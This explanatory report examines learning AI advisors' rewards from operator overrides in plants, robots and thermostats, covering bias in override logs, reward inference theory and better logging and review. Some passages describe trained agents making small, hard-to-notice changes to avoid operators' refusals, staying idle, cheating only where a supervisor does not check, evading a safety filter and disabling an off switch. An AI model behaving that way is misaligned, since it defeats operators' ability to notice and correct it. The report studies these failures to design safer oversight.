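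Rewarding the rescue creates a problem because the algorithm also credits the actions that led to it. Suppose the robot gets stuck, a person takes over, and the person's first action earns a bonus of 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a single critic, the action that got the robot stuck gains 0.9 in value, and the one before it gains 0.81. The robot would learn to get stuck because doing so leads to the rewarded rescue.

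Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two critics, which training adjusts towards different targets:

task critic: r + γ·Q_task(s′, a′)
optimistic critic: r + bonus + γ·Q_task(s′, a′)

Both critics use the task critic to estimate future reward, and the task critic never includes the bonus. The optimistic critic, which guides the policy, therefore adds 1 to the value of the person's action but nothing to the value of the mistake before it. As people intervene less often, bonuses become rarer and the two critics converge.

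Separating the critics made a large difference in tests. In a simple maze, a single critic spread the bonus over every square the program had visited, and the program got stuck before reaching the goal. In simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL with separate critics performed steadily for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but with a single critic, success fell as the bonus grew. An industrial advisor with a single critic could learn to propose setpoints that operators have to correct, if each correction earned it a bonus.

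RLIF needs no such barrier because it relies on the penalty flowing backward to find the cause of the trouble. But when someone takes over for an unrelated reason, the penalty also reaches earlier actions that were sound.

When four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, Q-OIL learned best. RLIF failed to learn in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed, though it might have done better with more training. A real two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in half its attempts, but never succeeded when trained with the strongest competing method. Q-OIL's own developers made these comparisons.

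Q-OIL and RLIF also use interventions for different purposes. Q-OIL requires a separate signal that the task is complete, such as software that detects a pen in a bowl, and uses interventions to reach that known goal faster. A badly timed takeover may therefore slow the robot down, but it doesn't change what counts as success. RLIF takes the goal from the interventions. A plant can measure purity and steam use, so overrides could help a program improve on those measures, as they do in Q-OIL. But a plant can't measure accidents that never happened, and a designer who wants overrides to fill that gap must assume, as RLIF does, that people step in at the right moments.

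### Assembly robots, thermostats and process plants

The closest industrial applications are in robotic assembly. SHaRe-RL, a method published in 2025, trains robots to fit industrial connectors together while a person demonstrates the task and corrects mistakes. It also limits the force the robot can apply, so protection against damage doesn't depend on the person reacting in time. Interlocks protect a plant in a similar way. Assembly suits these methods because each attempt is short, success is easy to see, and a person can reset the parts between attempts.

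Learning thermostats bring the same idea into homes. They adapt their heating schedule to the changes that occupants make by hand. A designer who wanted to express this as a reward might write

r = −(cost of energy) − c·(1 if an occupant changes the setting, otherwise 0).

The number c is the penalty for an override, expressed in money. If c is £1 and turning the heating down for an evening saves 20 pence, the thermostat should turn it down as long as the chance of an override is below 20 percent. If c is £2, the limit is 10 percent. The designer cannot work out the right value of c from the occupants' behaviour.

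Field experiments by Brandon and colleagues suggest that this matters for energy use. They installed smart thermostats in randomly chosen homes and found little evidence of savings over 18 months. They attributed this largely to people using the devices differently than engineering estimates had assumed. The experiments compared homes with and without smart thermostats, so they don't isolate the effect of learning from overrides. But if occupants' changes cancel the savings, a thermostat that learns to avoid prompting those changes will lose the savings too, and its log will contain fewer and fewer complaints.

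That may be an acceptable result for comfort. Occupants know best whether they feel cold, so their overrides measure comfort fairly directly. But an operator can be sincerely wrong about whether a column is close to an accident.

There seems to be no published account of a working process plant whose controller learned its reward from operators' overrides. The robotics methods would need to be adapted before they could learn from a plant's override log. A robot acts before the person takes over, so the action to penalise has already happened. In advisory mode, the operator refuses a recommendation before it takes effect, so a program that followed RLIF's rule literally would penalise the last recommendation the operator accepted. The designer would have to apply the penalty to the refused recommendation instead, without anyone seeing what it would have done.

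Industrial processes also respond slowly. Sirius allows two seconds for a person to react, but an operator may not step in until an hour after the decision that caused the trouble. If the controller acts once a minute and the discount factor γ is 0.9, a penalty of 1 shrinks to about 0.002 by the time it reaches a decision 60 steps earlier. With γ at 0.99 it is still about 0.55, but nearly everything else the controller did in that hour is penalized too.

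Several of these methods also learn by letting the program make mistakes until someone intervenes. Luo and colleagues list the safety of this trial and error as an unsolved problem. A mistake in fitting a peg into a hole wastes a few seconds, but on a live distillation column, learning would depend on an operator noticing each mistake in time.

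## Which biases in overrides distort the learned reward?

A reward learned from overrides reflects everything that makes operators step in, including distrust, habit and a busy shift. Some of these influences average out over a long log, but others are tied to particular actions and end up in the reward as if they were facts about the process. A simple model of the operator's choice shows which influences distort the reward in this way.

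### A model of the chance of an override

Suppose the chance that an operator overrides a recommendation is

P(override) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = a + S + D + H + W − E

where

- S is the recommendation's true shortfall, meaning how much worse it is than what the operator would do instead;
- D is the operator's distrust of the advisor;
- H is the pull of habit, which is larger for unfamiliar actions;
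- W is the effect of workload, which can be positive or negative;
- E is the effort of refusing;
- a sets the chance of an override when everything else is zero.

The formula is a logistic function, which turns any total z into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 50 percent, −1.10 gives 25 percent, and −2.94 gives 5 percent.

A learning system trained only on overrides can estimate the total z but not its parts. Adding any amount g to S and subtracting it from H changes neither z nor any prediction about the log. If operators refuse 5 percent of one kind of recommendation and 25 percent of another, the totals differ by about 1.85. That difference could come from a real shortfall, habit, or any mixture of the two, and the log would look the same in each case.

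How much a bias distorts the learned reward depends on whether it varies with the recommended action. Distrust that applies equally to every recommendation raises all the totals by the same amount, without changing their ranking. Workload that varies independently of the recommendations mostly makes differences between actions harder to detect. But if the advisor proposes most of its steam cuts during the busy morning hours, the learned reward will include a penalty for cutting steam that is actually due to the morning workload.

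The most harmful bias can come from the effort of refusing a recommendation. If a plant requires a written explanation only when an operator refuses a recommendation that affects safety, the extra work makes operators refuse fewer of these recommendations. A system that learns from refusals will then rate these recommendations too highly.

### How many refusals mark danger

The share of overrides that mark real danger depends on how rare unsafe recommendations are and how often operators refuse safe and unsafe ones. In an invented example, an advisor makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are unsafe. Operators refuse 80 percent of the unsafe ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. That makes 16 unsafe and 98 safe recommendations refused, so only 14 percent of the 114 overrides mark real danger. Operators accept the other 4 unsafe recommendations, which enter the log as good ones.

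The table changes one figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Overrides | Share of overrides that were unsafe | Unsafe recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 14% | 4 |
| Operators refuse every unsafe recommendation | 118 | 17% | 0 |
| Operators refuse 1% of safe recommendations | 26 | 62% | 4 |
| 200 recommendations are unsafe | 240 | 67% | 40 |
| 2 recommendations are unsafe | 101 | 2% | Fewer than 1 |

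Perfect detection barely raises the share, because the 98 needless refusals remain. Reducing those refusals raises it far more. The share also falls as the advisor improves, as with the circuit-board inspectors.

The learned reward can still be useful when the share is low. Operators in the example are eight times as likely to refuse an unsafe recommendation as a safe one. If the unsafe recommendations look different in the plant's data, a learning system can detect their higher refusal rate and rank them lower.

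The ranking fails when the data don't distinguish safe recommendations from unsafe ones. Suppose all 1,000 recommendations in the example look alike to the system, so it assigns them all their average refusal rate of 11.4 percent. Suppose also that operators refuse 25 percent of another kind of recommendation because it is unfamiliar, although it is never unsafe. Training to avoid overrides will then favour the first kind, even though it includes all the unsafe recommendations.

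### The price of a familiar action

Habit can also cost money without improving safety. In another invented example, an advisor can propose either a familiar or an unfamiliar action each hour. The two are equally safe, but the familiar one costs £100 an hour more. Operators override the familiar action 5 percent of the time and the unfamiliar one 25 percent of the time.

If the designer charges the learning system £c for each override, the expected hourly costs, measured from the cheaper action, are

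familiar: 100 + 0.05c

unfamiliar: 0.25c.

The familiar action has the lower total when 0.20c is more than 100, that is, when the penalty per override, c, is above £500. At £1,000 per override, the familiar action totals £150 and the alternative £250, so the system learns to propose the familiar one. Over a year of continuous running, this would cost the plant an extra £876,000 without making it safer.

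A designer could easily set the penalty that high, because anyone who regards each override as a possible accident averted will think £500 is far too little. A smaller penalty would fix this example but weaken the system's response to refusals that do concern danger, because the same £c applies to both kinds of refusal.

The preference may also sustain itself. After a few weeks, operators might have become used to the unfamiliar action and refused it only 5 percent of the time. Once the advisor stops proposing it, they cannot get used to it, and the logged refusal rate stays at 25 percent.

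### Late takeovers, mixed crews and hidden dangers

Other distortions can make an action look better or worse than it is, depending on who was watching and when.

| Source of the distortion | What looks worse than it is | What looks better than it is |
|---|---|---|
| Late takeover | Sound actions just before the takeover | The earlier action that caused the trouble |
| Differences between crews | Actions proposed mostly to a strict crew | Actions proposed mostly to a lenient crew |
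| Rare hazard | Usually nothing | An action that is dangerous only in conditions missing from the log |
| Danger that operators can't see | A safe action that alarms them | A dangerous action that seems normal |
| Changing trust | Proposals made soon after a failure | Proposals made after a long good run |

Researchers have examined late takeovers more directly than other override biases. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) models a supervisor who adds up a robot's recent errors and takes over once the total passes a threshold. The threshold is higher for a distracted supervisor than for an attentive one. A single serious error can trigger an immediate takeover, but small errors may accumulate for some time before the supervisor takes over.

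Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor takes over just before the crash, the robot can learn from the correction how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the path. They found that late interventions were less useful for training than prompt ones, both in simulated driving and with a simulated humanoid robot.

On a slow distillation column, a rule that penalises the controller's actions in the five minutes before an operator takes over may penalise only sensible adjustments and miss the earlier bad cut in steam.

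The delays in these experiments were partly deliberate, because Zhu and colleagues raised the target threshold as the robot improved, to imitate growing trust. But human supervisors also delayed without being told to. They sometimes failed to react in time, or noticed a mistake developing and waited to see whether the program would recover. Some took over too late to prevent a crash. A plant operator may have good reason to wait in the same way, since many disturbances settle by themselves.

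Combining overrides from different crews can create a preference that no crew holds. Suppose one crew refuses 5 percent of steam cuts and 5 percent of steam increases, while a stricter crew refuses 20 percent of each. If the advisor recommends 80 percent of its cuts but only 20 percent of its increases on the stricter crew's shifts, operators overall will refuse 17 percent of the cuts and 8 percent of the increases. A system trained on the combined log will learn to avoid steam cuts.

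Recording the crew would remove this error, but it would not settle whose judgement to follow when crews do disagree about steam cuts. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) note in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that reward learning in general doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

Override logs can also miss rare hazards. If a dangerous combination of conditions arises once in ten years on average, a two-year log has about an 82 percent chance of containing no example of it. The system then has to extrapolate from ordinary days, when operators may have allowed the same action hundreds of times.

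Operators also misjudge dangers that do occur. At Three Mile Island, they cut emergency cooling when the reactor needed it. A system that treated their action as a correction would have learned to do the same.

Hong and colleagues studied mistaken beliefs in a simpler setting, a simulated grid with a distant goal, a nearer stopping place worth less, and patches of lava. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going in the wrong direction. Simulated people who underestimated that chance headed for the distant goal even when the nearer stopping place was safer. A learning system that assumes their beliefs are accurate can explain the risk they take only by assigning the goal a higher value. Likewise, if operators accept a risky proposal because they underestimate how quickly pressure can rise, their acceptance will look like a considered judgement that the gain is worth the risk.

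Operators' trust in an advisor changes over time, so overrides from different years may not mean the same thing. Suppose an advisor proposed mostly large steam cuts in its first year, when operators distrusted it, and mostly small ones in its second. Large cuts will look worse in the log, even if operators would have treated both sizes alike in either year. After a long run of good proposals, operators may trust the advisor enough to let a bad one pass, which makes that proposal look better than it was.

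### Why more data does not remove the bias

A longer log averages out errors that are as likely to go one way as the other. If operators occasionally press the wrong button, for example, these slips can distort a comparison based on 100 recommendations but will hardly affect one based on 10,000.

In the habit example, the two actions are equally safe, so an accurate measure of danger would show no difference between them. The refusal rates differ by 20 percentage points. With 100 recommendations of each kind, the standard error of that difference, a measure of its random variation, is about 5 points. With 10,000 of each, it is about half a point. The expected squared error is

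(bias)² + (random variance) / n

where n is the number of recommendations of each kind. More data shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first at 20² = 400. The plant ends up with a very precise measurement of its operators' habits, and a designer who takes the precision for accuracy will have more confidence in the wrong answer.

Adding more crews or sites helps only if their biases differ.

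### Inferring what irrational people want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate an agent's biases from its aims. A system would therefore need more than override data to learn operators' biases and subtract them.

They describe a person by a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and bias. Together they produce the person's behaviour, or policy:

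p(R) = π.

A learning system observes the behaviour π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because one can define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.

Suppose operators always refuse to cut steam when a condenser is out for cleaning. At least these explanations fit their behaviour perfectly:

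- They want to avoid steam cuts in that situation, and they act on it without error.
- They have no preference at all and follow a fixed routine.
- They want steam cuts, and they always do the opposite of what they want.

The last explanation sounds absurd, but a preference for simple explanations would not eliminate it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of the reward and the direction of the planner takes very little extra code, so the opposite of any explanation is about as simple as the original.

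All three explanations are also close to the simplest possible, since a program can build each of them directly from the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account would be longer because it would have to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. Their results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no agreed definition.

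The argument assumes that the learning system knows the person's behaviour perfectly from the start, so more data would not remove the difficulty. This difficulty also differs from a more familiar ambiguity in reward learning, which researchers can in principle resolve by watching a fully rational person in enough different environments.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. A designer can build in such assumptions. For example, it is reasonable to assume that plant operators don't want accidents, which rules out the third explanation.

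However, that assumption doesn't help distinguish a real danger from a fixed routine, which is the distinction that matters for overrides. That requires knowledge from outside the log, such as an engineer's calculation of how the column behaves with one condenser missing. Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

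Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a reward inferred from people simply as information about their behaviour, which may not represent what those people find rewarding. On that view, a reward learned from overrides describes what operators tend to refuse. It may help predict their refusals, but a designer needs a further argument before using it as a measure of safety.

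### How accurate does the model of the operator need to be?

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that knows nothing about how people plan. A designer normally assumes some model of this, such as the noisily rational choice described earlier, but the model will be somewhat wrong. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard models of behaviour are well known to be wrong in most applications. The important question is how much a small error in the model distorts the reward.

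In the worst case, a small error in the model of how a person acts can cause a large error in the learned reward. Hong and colleagues show this for tasks in which actions can take any value in a range, as a temperature setpoint can. For any model and any set of recorded actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

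Hong and colleagues' construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, so an operator would have to behave as the model predicts at every temperature except the few in the log. They consider this unlikely in practice and also prove a more encouraging result.

They measure the error in the model by its divergence from real behaviour,

K = Σ P_real · ln(P_real / P_model)

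where the sum runs over the possible actions, and K is then averaged over the situations the person meets. Under one main condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most

(2/c)·K

where c is a positive constant that depends on the kind of behaviour. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the error in the reward. The condition is roughly that as a reward rises steadily, people can't turn away from an action and later come back to it. Hong and colleagues show that some simple navigation problems break this condition.

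In the habit example, suppose a model that ignores habit predicts a refusal rate of 5 percent for both actions. For the familiar action K is zero. For the unfamiliar one it is

0.25·ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.75·ln(0.75/0.95) ≈ 0.23.

If half the proposals are unfamiliar, the average is about 0.11, and another million log entries would not change it. Adding habit to the model would reduce it, but the designer would first need to know how large the effect of habit is.

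Hong and colleagues also tested the idea by recording ten people as they steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad, then training a program to imitate the group. The people tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A system that assumed they were competent pilots would tend to infer that the pad was closer to the middle than it was. As the researchers moved the system's assumptions from a near-perfect pilot towards the real behaviour, its error in locating the pad fell. They saw no sign that a small error in the model of the pilot caused a large error in the inferred reward.

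This is good evidence that better models of people help, but the task was much easier than learning a reward for a plant, because the system only had to find one number, the position of the pad. The theory also assumes that the data would identify the right reward if the model were correct, so it does not address the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise. And in a plant, nobody has a known true reward against which to measure the error in the learned one.

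A bias does less harm when the designer knows about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared systems given the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with systems built to always assume noisy rationality. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself.

In one of their examples, a short-sighted person heads for a reward at the bottom of a grid because they can't see a larger one at the top. A system that assumes the person saw both rewards infers that the bottom one can't be much smaller than the top one. An operator near the end of a shift might similarly reject a cut in steam whose benefit would come only after handover, and a system that assumed the operator was considering the period after handover would infer that the cut had little value.

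A wrong model of when supervisors step in can also lead researchers to choose the wrong learning method. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods using different kinds of simulated supervisors and compared each ranking with one based on real people. Simulated supervisors that stepped in when progress stalled produced the same ranking as real people. Those that responded to single bad actions, or stepped in at random, produced rankings that matched less well.

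Later theoretical work has identified which modeling errors several standard methods can tolerate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) nevertheless holds that neither ambiguity nor wrong models can realistically be eliminated, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Even an advisor that adjusts one temperature on one column may not be narrow enough, because operators refuse its adjustments for reasons that range from a radio call about a leaking pump to something that happened last winter.

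### What training for fewer overrides rewards

The biases described so far come from how a system interprets old overrides. Another arises when training penalises the advisor for overrides, because this shifts its proposals towards those operators are least likely to stop. These include safer proposals, but also ones that are familiar, small or hard to notice.

Before operators can object to a proposal they have to notice it, so

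chance of an override = (chance of noticing) × (chance of objecting once noticed).

Training can reduce either the chance that operators notice a change or the chance that they object once they notice it. Suppose, with invented figures, that operators notice 90 percent of 2-kelvin cuts in a column's temperature and object to 20 percent of those they notice. The chance of an override is then 18 percent. If the advisor makes four half-kelvin cuts instead, operators might notice only 20 percent of them and object to 5 percent of those. Each cut then has a 1 percent chance of an override, for an expected total of 0.04 overrides. The expected penalty falls by more than three-quarters, but the column ends at the same temperature, so any danger from that temperature remains.

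This can happen without anyone programming the advisor to hide anything, because trial-and-error training keeps the patterns that receive fewer penalties. A series of small cuts is one such pattern, and making proposals during a shift change or a flood of alarms could be another.

If overrides are the only reward signal, an advisor can also score well by proposing nothing, since operators then have nothing to refuse. This is less likely to work for a robot, because a supervisor will probably take over from an arm that stops moving. In advisory mode, operators may not react to a missing proposal, even when the plant badly needs one. Adding a reward based on purity or energy use would counter this, but how often the advisor proposes nothing would then depend on the size of the override penalty.

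In a process plant, a small move limits the damage if it is wrong and gives operators time to see its effect, and a familiar move has a track record. Training an advisor for fewer overrides might therefore make it somewhat safer in normal operation, though less profitable. The risk from such training is greatest in an upset, when the right action may be large, urgent and new to the crew.

### Learning systems that ignore interruptions

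A system may learn to avoid overrides even if its designer sets no penalty for them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. In simplified terms, the average reward for working outside is then 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, although its owner wanted the outside job done first.

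"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour that is not part of the task. In the paper's terms, a learning system is safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. It then has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

Some standard algorithms already have this property, depending on how they estimate the value of an action. Q-learning uses

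r + γ·(value of the best next action)

while another algorithm, Sarsa, uses

r + γ·(value of the next action actually taken).

Suppose that after a steam cut, the advisor's best next action is worth 10, but half the time the operator takes over and does something worth 4. Ignoring immediate reward and discounting, Q-learning values the steam cut at 10. Sarsa values it at 7, because it averages in the operator's actions. If another proposal is worth 8 and never leads to a takeover, Q-learning will still recommend the steam cut, but Sarsa will recommend the alternative. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa can be made safely interruptible too, with a small change that makes it learn from the action it would have chosen itself instead of the one the operator imposed.

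This removes the incentive to avoid overrides, but it also prevents the system from learning about danger from an operator's intervention. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has given the system a correct reward for the task, but designers usually turn to overrides because they lack one. The result does not apply to RLIF, which treats the takeover itself as a penalty.

The proof also has conditions that a plant could hardly meet. It describes what happens in the long run, and it requires the system to keep trying every action in every situation indefinitely, which on a live column would include dangerous actions.

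Nor can an interruption be certain to work. If operators always stopped the system in some situation, it would never learn what its own actions do there, so the proof allows the system to ignore some presses of the stop button. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the share it ignores after t steps is

c′ / ln t

where the designer chooses c′ between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, the system would still ignore about 7 percent of presses after a million steps, or nearly two years at one step a minute. A smaller c′ reduces the share but also slows the exploration on which the proof depends. A plant would need a separate stop that always works, as interlocks already provide.

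Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every kind of learning algorithm can be made safely interruptible. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the analysis to other changes that a supervisor, or a fault, might make to a system's actions. They found that an algorithm's response to these changes depends on what it optimises. Methods that search for whichever behaviour collects the most reward take full account of overrides and may learn to get around them.

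A small artificial task demonstrated this. A program could do a job in a simulation or in reality, and in either case could do it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward for an extra point. The real job earned a higher reward. Before the program could do the real job, a supervisor checked how it would behave in the simulation and aborted the job if it cheated there. The table shows what each algorithm had learned in all 100 training runs.

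| Algorithm | Job it chose | Behaviour in the simulation | Behaviour in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor stops it |
| Modified Sarsa | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor stops it |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulated | Cheats | Would cheat, but avoids the real job |
| Evolution strategies, a search method | Real | Honest | Cheats, and the supervisor lets it |

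The search method collected the most reward because it behaved well only where the supervisor checked. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and the modified Sarsa are preferable, even though they collected less reward, because their repeated attempts to cheat make the flaw in the reward obvious. The task has only three situations, so it shows that training can produce such behaviour but not how likely that is in a plant. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a learning program found ways to get around an automatic filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

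In a control room, an advisor that ignored overrides would keep proposing the steam cut that operators keep refusing. Engineers might notice the pattern and correct the reward. Operators might also tire of refusing and eventually accept the cut.

Ignoring overrides can also make a system ignore damage to its own equipment. In another test, a program could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The algorithms that left their off switch alone also picked up the whisky, because they disregarded both kinds of interference with their actions, while those that avoided the whisky disabled the off switch. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by deciding in advance which kinds of interference count as part of the task. For a plant, this would mean telling the learning system whether a steam valve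 failed to move because an operator held it or because it was stuck.

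## How can override records be made more informative?

A learning system can distinguish an operator's decision from a stuck valve only if the plant records which one it was. Similarly, a plant can reduce most biases in override data only by collecting information that an ordinary log leaves out. Better logging is usually the cheapest way to start. Reviews, experiments and changes to the learning system cost more but can address biases that logging can't.

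### What to log

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight partner agencies, advises plants to log the inputs and outputs of AI systems with timestamps. It also recommends giving the AI its own identity in the log, separate from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, if an AI advisor changed setpoints through an operator's account, the changes would look like the operator's.

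A plant that wants to learn from overrides needs further records.

| Record | Distortion it reduces | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen showed, and whether anyone opened it | Unread proposals that pass as approved | Opening a proposal doesn't prove that anyone read it |
| The choices open to the operator | Refusals that only mean "not that much" | Small, if the software already holds them |
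| Active alarms and other tasks | Effects of workload | Alarm counts miss phone calls and repairs |
| A code for the crew | Differences between strict and lenient crews | Operators may fear that someone is scoring them |
| Edits, tightened limits and later reversals | Disagreement that leaves no refusal | Someone has to link entries made hours apart |
| Start and end of each disagreement | One decision counted as dozens | Needs a rule for when a new disagreement begins |

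Applying the rule in the last row takes some judgement. If an operator refuses the same steam cut 36 times during a three-hour pump repair, the log should count the refusals as one disagreement. If the plant switches to a different feedstock halfway through the repair, counting two may be fairer.

Override records are also more informative when they include what the equipment was doing at the time, so that a generator already providing frequency response, for example, isn't mistaken for one that engineers rejected.

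Richer logs also create a security problem. CISA warns that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan a more targeted attack on a plant. An override log would be especially useful to them because it shows which readings operators distrust and which limits they work around. Vendors may want the same data for training, and CISA suggests that plants control this with an explicit policy on data use.

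### Asking for a reason

Even complete instrument records leave out things the operator knows, such as a radio call about a leaking pump. A plant could therefore ask operators why they overrode the system, using a short list of reason codes: equipment trouble that the instruments don't show, a doubtful reading, conditions about to change, no time, usual practice, or not sure. It could then refer doubtful readings to an instrument technician and exclude overrides made for lack of time from the reward.

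A reason code can be useful even if operators sometimes choose the wrong one. They will make mistakes when they answer in a hurry, and they may choose "safety" because few supervisors would argue with it. Suppose that 15 of 100 refusals concern real danger, and that operators label 14 of these "safety" along with 20 of the other 85. Real danger then accounts for 41 percent of the refusals labelled "safety" and less than 2 percent of the rest.

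A plant can measure how accurate its own codes are by asking some operators again when they have more time, or by checking the codes against maintenance records. For example, if operators keep reporting a leaking pump, the maintenance records should show a repair order within days.

The question also makes refusing more work, which led to fewer rejections in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. A plant can limit this effect by letting a refusal take effect immediately and asking for the reason later, although an operator may not remember at the end of a twelve-hour shift what a reading looked like at the start. It can also ask about a random share of acceptances, so that accepting sometimes brings paperwork too.

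Engineers in a busy control room can't record a reason for every action. Dyke reports more than 200,000 balancing actions for June 2026. If engineers spent 30 seconds explaining each one, the work would take about 1,670 hours, or more than two people working around the clock all month. At its January 2026 meeting, NESO described a more selective approach, in which future systems would log key decision points and the actions taken, along with the rationale for them.

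### Blind review and replay

Reason codes record what operators believed. A plant can check whether those beliefs were right by having a panel of experienced operators and engineers review a sample of cases, including recommendations that operators accepted.

For each case, the panel sees the readings up to the moment of the decision and two options in random order: the recommendation, and the setting the operator kept or entered instead. If the operator accepted the recommendation, the second option is the previous setting. The panel judges whether either option was unsafe and which was better, without knowing which one the operator chose or what happened next. This prevents the panel from siding with a respected colleague or calling a decision careless because it turned out badly. NESO notes a similar problem with its own measure, skip rates, which assume perfect hindsight that engineers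 don't have in real time.

A simulator can also replay both options, ideally many times with slightly different readings, since the true state of the plant is never known exactly. But a simulator and a panel that sees only the log are both missing anything the operator knew that nobody recorded. The panel could therefore judge each case twice, before and after reading the operator's reason. If the reason changes the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe", the operator knew something important that the plant wasn't measuring.

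An invented example shows what such a review can establish. A plant has logged 10,000 recommendations, and the panel reviews 400 of them.

| Operator's choice | Number in the log | Reviewed | Judged unsafe | Estimated unsafe in the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 1,000 | 100 | 15 | 150 |
| Accepted | 9,000 | 300 | 3 | 90 |

The estimates imply that 15 percent of the refused recommendations were unsafe, and that operators refused 150 of about 240 unsafe recommendations, or 63 percent. A review of refusals alone would have missed the other 90.

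At 20 minutes a case, this review would take the panel about 133 hours, and the result would still be uncertain. Finding 3 unsafe cases among 300 is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a total of about 19 to 260 among all 9,000 acceptances. Even if the figure of 150 is exact, the operators may therefore have caught anywhere from 37 to 89 percent of the unsafe recommendations. The panel could also reach about 3 unsafe verdicts in 300 by mistake alone, if it wrongly calls 1 percent of safe recommendations unsafe.

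### NESO's end-of-shift analysis

NESO has worked on explaining control-room decisions on a much larger scale. Its *NIA Project Annual Progress Report Document* (2025) describes a project that aimed to specify two tools. One would show engineers the reasons for recent skips in real time so that they could avoid similar ones, and the other would let analysts study past skips.

The project team changed the plan after consulting control-room staff and studying how they work and judge their own performance. The next phase would develop a tool for analysis after the event, either at the end of a shift or over a longer period. NESO doesn't list the staff's objections, but an engineer issuing the next instruction might not want an explanation of the last one. The choice applies only to this project, since other control-room tools track the skip rate in near real time.

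Analysis at the end of a shift may also produce better data, because it can't influence the decisions made during that shift. But by then the engineer can no longer correct an accidental skip.

The team planned to train models to predict the number and volume of instructions, then use statistical methods to find which factors in the data most affected the predictions. It did not plan to ask engineers about each decision. NESO considers direct methods impractical, slow and expensive given the number of instructions in a shift. Modelling can cover every shift, but it can't identify a cause that nobody recorded. A factor that helps predict a decision also may not be its cause, as NESO's later reversal on positive reserve illustrates.

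The project defines a decision as issuing an instruction. If an engineer considers a battery and deliberately leaves it alone, the data records no decision, even though an explanation of skips needs to cover such choices.

The progress report dates from May 2025, before work on the new tool had begun, so it is evidence of what control-room staff preferred, not of how well the tool explains skips. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Methodology*, the project's public summary, lists expenditure of £1 million. A single plant has far fewer decisions to explain but also fewer people to share the cost.

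### Correcting for operators and for noise

Once override records show who refused what, analysts can estimate how often each operator tends to refuse and adjust for it. A refusal from someone who rarely refuses then counts for more than one from someone who often does.

Estimates based on a few shifts need caution. Suppose an operator has refused 6 of 20 recommendations, or 30 percent, while the plant's average is 10 percent. A common approach is to mix the operator's record with the average, for instance by adding 40 imaginary recommendations refused at the average rate:

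(6 + 4) / (20 + 40) ≈ 17 percent.

If the operator goes on to refuse 60 of 200, the estimate rises to 27 percent, because the operator's own record now outweighs the average.

This adjustment removes differences between operators but not habits they all share. It can also remove good judgement, since the strictest operator may be the one who spent ten years repairing the pumps. Only the reviewed cases can show whether strict operators refuse more unsafe recommendations in particular or just more recommendations of every kind.

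The reviewed cases can also help to correct the rest of the log. Let q be the share of recommendations that operators refuse, u the share that are unsafe, s the chance that operators refuse an unsafe one, and f the chance that they refuse a safe one. Then

q = s·u + f·(1 − u), so u = (q − f) / (s − f).

Take the earlier example of two equally safe actions, where operators refuse 5 percent of the familiar one and 25 percent of the unfamiliar one. Suppose a review finds that operators refuse 80 percent of unsafe recommendations of either kind, 4.2 percent of safe familiar ones and 24.4 percent of safe unfamiliar ones. The estimated unsafe shares are

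familiar: (0.05 − 0.042) / (0.80 − 0.042) ≈ 1 percent

unfamiliar: (0.25 − 0.244) / (0.80 − 0.244) ≈ 1 percent.

The correction has removed the effect of habit. If the designer had used the familiar action's figure of 4.2 percent for both, the unfamiliar action would have seemed unsafe 27 percent of the time. The designer therefore has to estimate the error rates separately for each kind of recommendation, which requires a larger review.

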